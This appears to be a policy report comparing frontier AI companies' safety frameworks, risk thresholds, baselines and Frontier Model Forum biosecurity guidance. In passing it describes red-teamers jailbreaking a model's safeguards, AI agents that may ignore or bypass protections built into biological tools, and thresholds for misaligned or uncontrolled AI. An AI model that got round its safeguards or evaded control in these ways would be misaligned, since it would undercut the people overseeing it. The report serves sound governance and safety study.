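Mass manipulation of voters is the hardest case. A model can write to millions of people individually, which no campaign staff could do, so there is a plausible marginal risk. But the harm is a distorted election, which the Forum's severity test doesn't count unless somebody dies or loses a great deal of money. Speed is also hard to judge, because persuasion may take months, while the result takes effect on a particular day and can be very difficult to reverse.

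British officials have also had trouble classifying it. In January 2025 they put disinformation on a separate list of slow-moving risks. On 14 July 2026 they gave interference in democratic processes its own section in the main register, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reported. The section covers attacks on election infrastructure, the deterioration of online information, harassment of candidates or voters, leaks of hacked material and foreign interference. The UK government, whose severity scale the Forum cited, now plans for such interference as a possible national emergency.

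Discrimination in hiring could be severe enough to fall within the Forum's range. If biased screening software cost a million applicants $20,000 each in lost pay, the total would be $20 billion. The route to this harm is also very believable, because it needs no new ability and no attacker. It is off the list because of the last feature. The harm builds up one application at a time, regulators can study it, and an employer can switch the software off. Somebody can therefore step in before most of the damage has happened, although applicants who have already been harmed don't get their lost years back.

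### Did the features produce the list?

The Forum doesn't seem to have used these features to choose the risks. Anthropic had published nearly the same list in September 2023, 21 months before the Forum set out the features. The Forum wrote that the features "explain why select risks warrant" special treatment, which sounds like a justification for a choice already made. It also doesn't name any risk that it considered and rejected, as it probably would have if it had used the features to choose.

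Outsiders have described the frameworks in similar terms. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), a memo that experts from universities, standards bodies and policy institutes wrote after a meeting, compares company frameworks with international risk management standards. It lists "predefined frontier risks" among the concrete mechanisms that the frameworks introduced, along with capability thresholds and triggers for testing. The experts saw predefining risks as a contribution. It also lets a company start building tests straight away, because the company knows which dangers it is looking for.

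If the four features alone had determined the list, it should have included other dangers. For example, thousands of AI trading agents could react to one another and crash a market, with no attacker and every agent following its instructions. The crash could be sudden and cost far more than tens of billions of dollars, and the agents would have made it possible, so it arguably has all four features. But it isn't a weapon or a cyberattack, and it counts as autonomous behaviour only on a very generous reading, because no agent disobeyed anyone.

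The Forum applied a looser standard to autonomy than it would have applied to hiring discrimination. In June 2025 it described autonomy as having no precedent and no settled method of assessment, which is an odd basis for saying that autonomy has a credible route to disaster. Supporters of including it can answer that a new danger never has a precedent and that waiting for one would defeat the purpose. That is a good argument for including autonomy, but it also shows how much judgement the credibility feature leaves to the people applying it.

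Still, the features do explain why a company might promise to halt a release over a pathogen but not over a biased recruitment tool. They are much more convincing as a test of which risks need action before release than as a test of which risks matter most. The Frontier Model Forum also proposes using them to judge newly identified risks. That would be a better trial of the features, since nobody would know the answer beforehand.

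### Slow, diffuse and political harms

Critics objected to this way of thinking before the Forum published its criteria. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" risks in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). Most discussion of AI catastrophe assumes the decisive kind, a single overwhelming event. She argues that many smaller disruptions, each survivable, could also weaken a society's institutions until an ordinary shock brings them down. A test applied to one event at a time would exclude each of these disruptions as too small.

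Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues make a more political argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that governments and companies treat people reasonably well partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI gradually replaces people in those roles, that need weakens, and people could permanently lose their influence without an attack or an AI rebellion. This harm would be severe and perhaps irreversible, so it meets half of the Forum's last feature. But it would be slow, and there would be no attacker for threat modelling to identify.

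Others object to prioritizing future catastrophes. When an open letter in 2023 called for a pause in training the most powerful models, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and colleagues replied that it focused on hypothetical dangers and neglected present ones, such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few companies. By their reasoning, a list of future catastrophes drawn up by those same companies would also draw attention away from present harms.

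The British register gives these critics some support. It is limited to "acute" risks, meaning distinct events that need an emergency response, while a separate process covers "chronic" risks, which wear a country down over time. The 2025 edition, which the Forum cited, lists the chronic risks in a table, including the effects of AI, disinformation, and disproportionate harm to vulnerable people. The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* assesses 26 chronic risks and explains that ordinary estimates of probability and impact work less well for such lasting, system-wide problems. It also notes that chronic risks can make acute ones more likely and more serious. The Forum based its sense of severity on the register of acute risks and did not use the companion list of chronic ones.

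The Forum has two replies. The first is that frameworks were never meant to cover every harm, because companies have other policies for the rest. Meta similarly says its newer framework complements its work in other domains. This is reasonable, and the British government divides its own work in much the same way. But the British government published its analysis of the slow risks, and the Forum has no workstream on them. A framework may require a company to hold back a model if it finds a dangerous biological ability, and the Forum doesn't claim that companies' other policies can do the same. Once OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework, the framework could no longer require it to hold back a model over persuasion.

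The other reply is that countries generally recognise these extreme risks, and in some cases already have international laws and norms about them, whereas culture may shape how people see other AI harms. This is plainly right for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, since treaties on all of them are decades old. It is much less convincing for autonomy, which the Forum calls entirely novel. In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether the next British register would include scenarios in which AI escapes human control. The minister Dan Jarvis answered that the 2025 edition already referred to AI as a chronic risk, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). International agreement also covers some of the other harms, so it doesn't separate the two groups very well. Many countries ban discrimination in hiring, for example, even if they disagree about what counts.

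The Forum leaves its list open, writing that further domains "may reach a similar consensus status". It also says that decisions about how much risk is acceptable need public debate as well as technical work. But it says domains get onto the list by consensus, which it measures by what its members have put in their frameworks. A harm could therefore have all four features and stay off the list until enough of those companies chose to add it.

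## Do the Forum's members use the same thresholds?

Companies that share a list of risks can still set different thresholds for acting on them. The Forum published an overview of thresholds in February 2025 and a comparison of its members' practices that June, but neither sets a common threshold. Much of the comparison is out of date. Anthropic, Google and Meta rewrote their frameworks in 2026, and OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its own, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

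### What a company can measure

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an issue brief, covers four kinds of threshold:

- A compute threshold is an amount of computing power used in training. It is easy to measure, but a small model can be dangerous and a large one harmless, so the Forum recommends it only as a first filter.
- A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and size of a harm. Aviation regulators use them, for example by capping the chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. AI developers lack the failure records to do the same.
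- A capability threshold is something a model can do, such as giving clear instructions for making a lethal and contagious pathogen.
- An outcome threshold starts from a disaster. The developer asks whether its model would open up a particular route to it.

Capability thresholds were the most common kind in early 2025. The Forum considers them a workable compromise, because testers can measure an ability more easily than a probability, and an ability is a better indicator of danger than the size of a training run. But these thresholds may not account for how people will use a system, and the same ability poses a different risk in a free app than in a tool for 20 vetted laboratories.

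Companies can combine the four kinds of threshold. Meta works back from outcomes to abilities, and it also uses compute much as the Forum suggests. Its framework covers a new model if Meta trained it with at least 10^26 operations, or if the model is likely to be unusually capable in one of the dangerous areas.

### Two tests, one after the other

In June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum described a sequence that its members broadly share. A model reaches an enabling capability threshold when it could make extreme harm possible if its developer released it without further safeguards. It then gets closer scrutiny and must meet an acceptable deployment threshold, with safeguards in place, before the developer releases it or trains it further.

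Suppose a company sets its cyber threshold in advance as the ability to break into a well-defended corporate network without expert help. Before adding safeguards to a new model, it gives the model hacking tools and lets it attack 20 simulated networks. The model breaks into six. It has crossed the enabling capability threshold, but the company may still be able to sell it.

The company trains the model to refuse requests for help with attacks, adds software that looks for suspicious accounts, and tightens security around the weights, the numbers that make up the model. Then it hires outsiders to try to get around these safeguards. In the first round they find a jailbreak within an afternoon, so the model fails the second test. After the company fixes the flaw, the testers get only fragments of an attack in three weeks of work, and the company decides that the remaining risk is acceptable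 for a paid online service. It would probably decide against publishing the weights, because anyone who downloaded them could retrain the model to stop refusing.

The Forum favors this "if-then" structure because a company doesn't have to build expensive safeguards for abilities that no model has yet, but still knows in advance when it will need them.

OpenAI went through a similar sequence with a real model in 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached "Critical", the top level in its framework. It based this on its own tests and on expert assessments. OpenAI classed Astra as Critical on 1 September but still began a limited release two days later, with safeguards that made the public version refuse advanced cyber requests.

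The second test is much vaguer than the first. In the versions that the Frontier Model Forum compared, OpenAI asked whether safeguards "sufficiently" minimised the risk, Microsoft whether they "effectively" reduced potential harms, and Amazon whether they "appropriately" mitigated the risks. Two careful people could disagree about whether the same test results met any of these standards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of OpenAI's 2025 text, argued that the sections on safeguards gave no level of assurance and so didn't amount to much of a commitment.

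Meta now gives some example numbers. On one set of questions about biological weapons, a model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when testers use typical techniques to get around its safeguards. Meta calls these figures illustrative and may raise them for riskier releases. Publishing specific figures lets outsiders challenge them, and the second looks lenient because a model could give unsafe answers to up to 60% of those prompts and still pass.

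### Compared with what?

Developers often define thresholds by uplift, which depends on what the new model is compared with. Suppose a new model lets a novice complete nine steps of a 20-step procedure. A novice would complete three steps with only the tools of 2023 and eight with today's rival models. The uplift is six steps over the 2023 tools but one step over the rival models.

Under the first approach, which the Frontier Model Forum calls a static standard, the company picks a date, such as 2023, and compares every later model with what people could do then. Under the second, a marginal risk assessment, the company counts only what its model adds to what is already available.

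A fixed baseline gives every model the same test. But if a free model already offers the same dangerous help, a company that withholds its own may lose customers without protecting anyone. The Forum doubts that developers could keep to a fixed baseline without industry-wide or international standards. It also points out that the world changes for reasons unrelated to AI, so a comparison with 2023 gradually becomes a less accurate measure of the danger people face.

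A marginal baseline avoids these problems but allows what the Forum calls "risk creep". In an invented example, the chance of a mass-casualty attack is 1% a year before any of five models is released. Every developer lets a release add at most 0.5 percentage points to the risk at the time. Each new model can do everything the earlier ones could, and a little more.

| Release (invented) | Risk before | Added by this model | Risk after | Total added since the start |
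|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0% | 0.4 points | 1.4% | 0.4 points |
| B | 1.4% | 0.3 points | 1.7% | 0.7 points |
| C | 1.7% | 0.4 points | 2.1% | 1.1 points |
| D | 2.1% | 0.3 points | 2.4% | 1.4 points |
| E | 2.4% | 0.4 points | 2.8% | 1.8 points |

All five developers follow the rule, and the risk nearly triples. If they had measured from the starting level of risk instead, B would have failed, because it takes the total to 0.7 points. Its developer would have needed stronger safeguards before releasing it.

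A single careless developer can have the same effect faster. If it publishes a model that adds three points at once, every rival with a slightly weaker model can truthfully say that its own release adds almost nothing.

The Forum has not chosen between the two baselines. It suggests that developers could promise to keep their safety standards at least as strict as the industry's current ones, and share enough information about their safeguards for others to check. That might stop a company from adopting weaker standards than its peers. But it wouldn't remove any of the 1.8 points in the example, since all five developers were equally strict.

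A company can also use a different baseline for each test. In mid-2025 Anthropic compared a model's abilities with a fixed 2023 baseline, but it could consider rivals' conduct when deciding which safeguards the model needed. A company that does this can acknowledge that a model is dangerous and still release it on the grounds that others have released something similar.

### The frameworks in 2026

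| Company and version | Domains | Names of thresholds | Baseline | If a rival has weaker safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Capability or usage thresholds | For novel weapons, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 | May argue that it adds little risk, but must publish the reasoning |
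| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment | Tracked and Critical Capability Levels | For misuse, a world without generative AI | May count this in favour of releasing a model or of lighter security |
| Meta, April 2026 | Chemical and biological; cyber; loss of control | Moderate, High and Critical risk thresholds | Mostly a world without general-purpose AI | No explicit rule |
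| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical; cyber; AI self-improvement | High and Critical capability thresholds | Allows for marginal risk | May relax its safeguards, under conditions |
| Microsoft, as of mid-2025 | At least two of the Forum's three | Capability Thresholds | Currently available tools, including open-weight models | The baseline already includes available rival models |
| Amazon, as of mid-2025 | At least two of the Forum's three | Critical Capability Thresholds | Public research and existing tools | The baseline includes rival models if they count as tools |

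#### Anthropic

Anthropic's position has changed most. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still included the company's 2023 promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. But it also allowed Anthropic to reconsider its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. In that case, Anthropic promised to stay more cautious than the rival and to call for regulation.

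Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

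Anthropic's firmest promises to delay now apply only to models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match such a model, it will hold the model back until it can make a strong safety case. It will also delay if all its competitors at that level have strong protections and its own are not yet as strong. In other cases it would "strongly consider" pausing. A model that helped an amateur make a known chemical weapon, but couldn't do AI research, would not trigger either promise.

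Anthropic has also written rules for arguing from marginal risk. If it judges the risk from the whole industry to be high and relies partly on that argument to go ahead, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how much the comparison affected its decision, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve. These rules would make risk creep much easier to see, but they don't limit how far it can go.

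#### Google

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) measures dangerous misuse against a world without generative AI. Because this baseline is fixed, a model can reach a Critical Capability Level even if several rivals' models already have. But when Google decides whether to release the model with safeguards, it can consider the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if a similar public model has few safeguards.

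Google doesn't list that consideration when it assesses deployment of models that could automate AI research or undermine human control. This makes sense because a rival's chatbot without safeguards doesn't make a misaligned model inside Google any safer, even though it may already give a poisoner the information he wants.

Rivals' behaviour can still affect security for every kind of model. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, says the company commits to a higher security standard for misuse risks. This slightly overstates the commitment, because Google DeepMind calls its security levels recommendations. It may adjust them if comparable public models have weaker protection or if it thinks the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

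#### Meta

In mid-2025 the Frontier Model Forum reported that Meta counted only harms that people couldn't already cause with existing tools, including other frontier models. Meta now excludes general-purpose AI from the existing tools it compares against. In the example with five releases, this means measuring the total the models add rather than what each one adds.

Meta's definitions of uplift studies and new harms are inconsistent. Uplift studies compare people who have the new model with a control group who don't, and under Meta's definition, the control group can use existing AI models. In the example of the 20-step procedure, such a study would find an uplift of one step, but Meta's definition of a new harm implies six.

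#### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) was the newest version when the Forum made its comparison. According to the Frontier Model Forum, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another company has verifiably released a similar system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must then announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other company's. These conditions are stricter than Google's, but they still allow risk creep because nobody has said how much of an increase is "meaningful", and each of the five invented releases might be judged too small to matter.

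OpenAI introduced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026). It includes risk tiers for cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. This list is closer to Google's than to the one in OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI still calls the foundation of its approach.

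#### Waiting for each other

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all let a rival's weaker safeguards affect their own decisions. Microsoft and Amazon do so less directly, through what they count as already available. Meta is the only member with no obvious way to do this, although its uplift studies may provide one.

Each company has a sensible reason to relax its safeguards when a competitor does. But if Google relaxes because OpenAI has, and OpenAI relaxes because Google has, both can end up with weaker safeguards than either would have chosen alone. Conditional promises can also strengthen safeguards. Anthropic has promised to match its competitors if all of them can show strong protections for the most capable models. But it needs strong evidence first, and the Forum's voluntary information-sharing agreement doesn't oblige members to prove that their safeguards work.

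### Names, definitions and levels

The members agree most on the names of the risks. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all cover chemical and biological weapons, and all four have some threshold for AI that automates research or escapes control. They agree less on cyberattacks, which Anthropic named as an example of catastrophic misuse in 2023 but which none of the four thresholds in its July 2026 policy covers. In June 2025 the Forum said that every member covers "two or more" of the three domains, and that would still be the strongest accurate claim.

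Members also differ in which CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) risks they cover. Google includes all four. Meta treats radiological and nuclear risks as emerging ones that need more research, because it thinks the main obstacle to a nuclear weapon is getting the materials. Anthropic has no threshold for radiological or nuclear risks.

The members agree less on definitions. Meta's definition of a cyber catastrophe can include large-scale online fraud, such as thousands of automated accounts that befriend victims and take their savings. Google's definition covers high-impact cyberattacks that cause severe harm, which does not clearly include romance fraud, even on a large scale. The companies also define catastrophe differently. Anthropic uses the word for existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and its threshold for novel weapons requires a potential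 disaster on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Meta's cyber outcomes require only large-scale casualties or "significant financial loss", without a specified figure.

Automated AI research shows how companies can share a definition and still act at different points. Google and Meta even use the same words, "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". But they and Anthropic would recognise it differently:

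- Google DeepMind gives no number for the acceleration. It has a separate, higher threshold for a model that can fully automate the work of any of its AI research teams at roughly the same cost.
- Meta looks at benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. Progress has accelerated if models reach the top of new benchmarks within six months of their release, in several fields, and do so at least twice in each field within 18 months. Meta also tests whether a model can do the typical tasks of a senior research engineer.
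- Anthropic requires progress to double, compared with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, with automation as a plausible cause. Alternatively, a model can pass by being able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost.

A model that could do a senior engineer's usual tasks but couldn't manage a whole research programme would meet one of Meta's tests for serious concern, but would fall some way short of Google's and Anthropic's tests for full automation. A later model that could replace the entire research staff, but at four times the cost, would meet Anthropic's threshold. It probably wouldn't meet Google's automation threshold, because the cost isn't comparable, although Google might catch it earlier under its test for acceleration.

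Anthropic changed this threshold again in July 2026 and admitted that it had been hard to make measurable. It clarified that a steady rate of progress wouldn't meet the threshold, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. The company reasoned that if other obstacles kept offsetting AI's help, the trend would probably continue rather than accelerate.

The levels for cyber are even harder to compare. Google's one-sentence threshold is met when a model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional severe harm. Meta starts with hacking exercises in which the model has to find a hidden piece of text. If the model solves fewer than 75% in every category, with ten attempts at each exercise, Meta treats the cyber risk as moderate or lower. If it solves 75% or more in any category, Meta provisionally rates the risk High and moves on to realistic tests. One result that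 would confirm the rating is a completed attack on a simulated corporate network that sets off no alarm. Outsiders can tell from these numbers when Meta would act, while Google's threshold leaves much more to the company's judgement.

The members' policies also differ on what happens after a model crosses a threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of 12 companies' policies, found conditions for halting development in eight of them. Those eight include the policies of every Forum member except Amazon, five in all. All six members had provisions on how often to test models and on drawing out a model's full abilities during tests. These counts are good evidence that the members' frameworks share a structure, but they can't show whether two companies would halt at the same point.

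When Meta revised its framework in April 2026, it made its thresholds easier to reach but loosened the restrictions on models that reach them. A model used to count as High or Critical mainly if it "uniquely" enabled a disaster, meaning the disaster couldn't happen without it. Now it only has to contribute substantially. The instruction for a Critical model has changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and for a High one from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". In both cases, Meta may go ahead if its safeguards reduce the risk enough. By contrast, Anthropic has promised to delay a model that could automate AI research while the company holds a significant lead.

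## What has the Forum standardised on biological and nuclear risks?

The Forum has gone furthest towards common rules in biology. Between December 2024 and July 2026 it published five briefs on how to test a model's biological abilities, what to publish about the tests, when the results call for action, which safeguards to add, and what changes when a model can operate scientific software by itself. No member has to follow the briefs, so their value depends on whether companies that read them would test the same things and act on the same results. The Forum has mostly left each company to decide which results call for action.

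### Sorting the tests

Companies were already testing their models for biological dangers in 2024, but "evaluation" could mean a multiple-choice quiz at one company and an experiment with volunteers at another. That December, the Frontier Model Forum proposed common names for the tests. It sorted the tests by how testers run them (method) and what they measure (domain).

| Dimension | Category | Meaning |
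|---|---|---|
| Method | Benchmark evaluation | A fixed, repeatable set of questions or tasks, usually with automatic scoring |
| Method | Red-team exercise | People play an attacker and adapt to the model's answers |
| Method | Controlled study | One group works with the model and another without it |
| Domain | Scientific knowledge | General facts and concepts in biology |
| Domain | Scientific reasoning | Research skills, such as reviewing literature or interpreting a graph |
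| Domain | Hazardous biological knowledge | Specialised knowledge that would help with a step towards a weapon |
| Domain | Automated processes | Whether the model can do such work itself |

A test in any of these domains can also be a safeguard evaluation, if testers run it with the model's protections switched on.

A developer that has only quizzed its model on biology has used one of the three methods in this table and covered one or two of the four domains. A high quiz score is weak evidence that a novice could complete real laboratory work with the model's help, which a controlled study would test directly.

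The Forum added a list of 18 public tests and reports from 2023 and 2024. Nine came from four of its members (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI) and none from Amazon or Microsoft. Twelve of the 18 used benchmarks, six used red-teaming and six used controlled studies; some used two methods. But the Forum labelled them only by method, so the list doesn't show which domains lacked tests, although finding such gaps was one reason for having a taxonomy.

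Safety work in languages other than English is another gap. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, and developers rarely do safety training in any language but English. A company that has tested its model's refusals only in English doesn't know whether the model would refuse the same requests in Swahili.

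### Deciding what to publish

Publishing a biological test can be dangerous in itself. It might reveal something useful to an attacker, which biosecurity specialists call an information hazard, or simply give malicious people the idea, which they call an attention hazard. To limit both, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) has three levels of disclosure:

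- Anyone may see the research question, the general method, the participants' backgrounds, the main findings and the study's limitations.
- Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers, may also see the full threat model, the detailed methods and a detailed interpretation of the results.
- Only those who need them, such as the model's developer or a national security agency, may see specific weaknesses in a model, its training data and private test sets.

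After reading this document, companies that used to announce only that their models had passed would also publish an example question, with hazardous details removed, and the scores of any human participants, while companies that used to publish everything would withhold some of it.

Eight of the 18 items on the Forum's list can move to a different tier depending on the results. If a model crosses a capability threshold, the researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish little more than an overall risk level. Some experts also told the Forum that a company should disclose more when it claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, so that outsiders can check. Each rule is sensible, but together they mean that the public would learn more about harmless models than about dangerous ones. The company deciding what to withhold also has a product to sell,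 and the Forum doesn't propose any outside check on whether the withheld details were hazardous.

The guidance is also inconsistent about publicly available models. The Forum says researchers should name such a model even if doing so adds some hazard, because outside experts can then help fix the problem. It later says they should not publish that a particular model has an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. A company that found such a weakness in a model with millions of users could cite the guidance to justify either naming the model or withholding the finding.

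In a footnote, the Forum reports a disagreement, which is unusual for its publications. Many experts wanted companies to publish how they had enhanced a model for testing, for example by giving it extra tools. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether a model scored low because it is weak or because the testers didn't try very hard. The Forum put these details in the middle tier because there wasn't enough agreement, but it doesn't say who objected.

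The Forum applies similar caution to its own work. On its *AI-Bio Workstream* page, it promises that experts will review material carefully before publication. Its AI Safety Fund paid for a dataset of about 1,000 test prompts about bacterial threats, which was still awaiting a review for information hazards when the Forum reported on it in December 2025.

### A threshold for non-experts

In May 2025 the Frontier Model Forum reported that all six members used "slight variations" of the same biological threshold. A model reaches it when it significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources. This is the closest the Forum has come to a common rule on biology. Several members have rewritten their frameworks since, but these were the versions it compared:

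| Member | Whom the model helps | What it helps them do |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A non-expert | Reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon |
| Anthropic | People with a basic science or engineering background | Obtain, produce or deploy a CBRN weapon |
| Google DeepMind | Someone with few resources | Become much more able to cause mass casualties |
| Meta | Small groups of low or moderate skill | Carry out complex chemical and biological work |
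| Microsoft | A low-skilled person (Critical) or a medium-skilled one (High) | Develop and deliver a known CBRN threat |
| OpenAI | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat |

The variations are more than "slight". Anthropic's threshold required help with only one of obtaining, producing or deploying a weapon, while Amazon's required both reliable production and reliable deployment. Anthropic's typical novice had a science degree, but Microsoft called such a person "medium-skilled". OpenAI compared the model with the tools of 2021, while Anthropic compared it with the online resources of 2023.

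All six also used a word like "significant", "meaningful" or "material" without defining it. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledged that this leaves the decision to each developer's judgement and makes companies harder to compare. It suggested that the industry might eventually agree on a definition, but its two later briefs on biology don't include one.

Crossing this threshold is mainly a reason to do more tests or add safeguards, because someone with good instructions may still lack a laboratory or the materials. The Forum also advises developers to look at several abilities together rather than rely on a single test. These include whether the model can generate plausible ideas for threats, help people acquire materials, troubleshoot laboratory work, or do biological research by itself. For each ability, the Forum suggests a suitable method from its taxonomy, such as controlled studies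 to find out whether a model helps novices troubleshoot, or red-teaming by biosafety experts to judge its ideas. The Forum admits that nobody yet knows exactly which combination of evidence is enough.

The threshold deals mainly with novices making known agents, where the danger is that many more people could do what only specialists can do today. If a model helps an expert make a new agent, the number of possible attackers may hardly change, but the agent could be worse than any that exists, and doctors might have no vaccine or test for it. In May 2025, the only point on which all members fully agreed was that it is important to measure how much models help low-skilled people. Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI also had thresholds for experts or state weapons programmes, while those the Forum listed for Amazon and Google DeepMind covered only people without much expertise or money.

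RAND researchers, whose conclusions appear in Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, argue that restrictions on information and materials might stop an individual with few resources. They argue that a state or another sophisticated group may be able to get around these restrictions, so it has to be deterred in other ways.

Help for experts is also harder to measure. In *2025 in Review*, Mueller and Donoughe describe the plans of SecureBio, the non-profit that built the Virology Capabilities Test. They call help for "super-experts" the most challenging case. A company can recruit 60 students for an experiment, but some viruses don't have 60 leading specialists. Nobody can safely check whether a new pathogen would work, either.

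This matters more as models improve. In June 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI warned that AI systems "outperform PhD-level virologists" on many biotechnology questions, according to Semafor's *AI executives make rare collective warning on bioweapons threat*. The executives were campaigning for a law at the time, and answering questions isn't the same as doing laboratory work. But if they are even roughly right, the best models may soon all be past the novice threshold. The threshold would then no longer help a company decide which of its new models need extra protection, and the companies have agreed much less about what to use instead.

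### One result from test to decision

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model helps people with a basic science degree solve laboratory problems. It gives 60 volunteers harmless procedures that stand in for dangerous ones. Thirty use the model without its safeguards, and 18 succeed. The other 30 use only a search engine, and 6 succeed.

In the Forum's taxonomy this is a controlled study of hazardous biological knowledge, because anyone making a weapon would need the same troubleshooting skills. The company would normally publish its research question, study design, the volunteers' backgrounds and both success rates (60% and 20%). It would also publish the study's limitations, including that with only 30 people in each group, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 17 to 63 percentage points. It would share the full threat model and detailed procedures only with trusted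 experts. If a tester had found a particular flaw in the model, the company would tell only the people who needed to know until it had fixed the flaw.

Next the company has to decide whether the gap is "significant", and the Forum doesn't give a number. Suppose the company also has evidence that biosafety experts found the model's advice sound, while another test showed that the model was little help in acquiring materials. Under Anthropic's wording from May 2025, the company could easily decide that the model had crossed the threshold, because helping with production alone was enough. Under Amazon's wording, it could decide that it had no evidence yet of reliable production and deployment. Both decisions would be compatible with the Forum's brief.

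If the company decides that the model has crossed the threshold, it may replace the success rates in its public report with a statement that the risk is high. It then adds safeguards and runs the study again with them in place. Seven of the 30 people with the model now succeed, about the same as with a search engine. This result counts towards the acceptable deployment threshold, but the volunteers weren't trying to get around the safeguards, so the company still needs testers who will try to do so.

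### Choosing safeguards

The company in this example would find 21 possible safeguards in the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025). They fall into five groups:

- Capability limitation removes dangerous knowledge from a model, for example by filtering its training data.
- Behavioural alignment trains the model to refuse harmful requests.
- Detection and intervention means watching how people use the model and stepping in when something looks wrong.
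- Access control limits who can use the model, or which of its abilities they can use.
- Ecosystem mitigations help other organisations with their own defences. For instance, developers can help companies that sell synthetic DNA to spot suspicious orders.

Only two of the 21 measures were in every member's framework in July 2025: training the model to refuse harmful requests and automatically monitoring its inputs and outputs. Some, such as data filtering and releasing a model in stages, were in one or several frameworks. The Forum marked others as experimental, including checking users' identities and teaching a model plausible but false information about dangerous procedures. This false information might also mislead honest scientists.

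Every safeguard on the list has a known weakness. Filtering, for example, can remove knowledge that vaccine researchers need. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends layering several safeguards that don't all fail in the same way. If two safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous requests and their failures are unrelated, only 1% of dangerous requests get past both, compared with 10% if they miss exactly the same ones.

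After reading this, a developer that had relied only on refusals would add other kinds of protection, chosen for a specific threat scenario, and test whether they worked. But the Forum says the list isn't prescriptive and doesn't recommend any particular combination, so two companies could both follow the advice and end up with very different protections.

The Irish Times (2026) reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had trusted access programmes, which vet users before giving them advanced capabilities. Fourteen months earlier, the Forum still listed identity checks of this kind as experimental. The companies may not have got the idea from the Forum, though, because their own experts helped it write the list.

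Members have also lobbied for one of the ecosystem measures, screening DNA orders, although the Forum itself has a policy against lobbying. The Forum had pointed out that no law requires DNA sellers to screen their orders. According to Mint's *AI is making bioweapons easier to design*, executives including the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI signed a letter asking Congress for mandatory screening and for records of what customers buy, as did several DNA manufacturers. In February 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar had introduced a bill to require screening.

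### Agents that use biological tools

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) covers the risks of AI agents using specialised biological AI tools. Scientists increasingly use these tools, which are trained on biological data, to design or analyse biological material. The tools are often difficult to operate without training in both biology and computing. An AI agent, meaning a model that can plan a task and use other software to carry it out, could operate them on someone's behalf.

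The Forum describes two ways agents might increase these risks. They might lower the barriers to entry by letting people without the necessary training use advanced tools. They might also raise the "ceiling of harm" by helping sophisticated groups develop threats that were previously out of reach. This is again the distinction between novices and experts, but here the Forum gives both about the same amount of space.

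A company that follows this advice would test the agent and the tools together, because an untrained person could use both to design something dangerous even if the agent couldn't do it alone and most people couldn't use the tools themselves. The company would also monitor the agent separately from its chatbot, because signs of misuse may appear in the software the agent runs or the data it opens, even when each message looks innocent. It might require extra authorisation and human review for the riskiest work. The Frontier Model Forum cites recent RAND experiments as evidence that protections built into the tools are unlikely to be enough alone, since an agent may ignore or bypass them.

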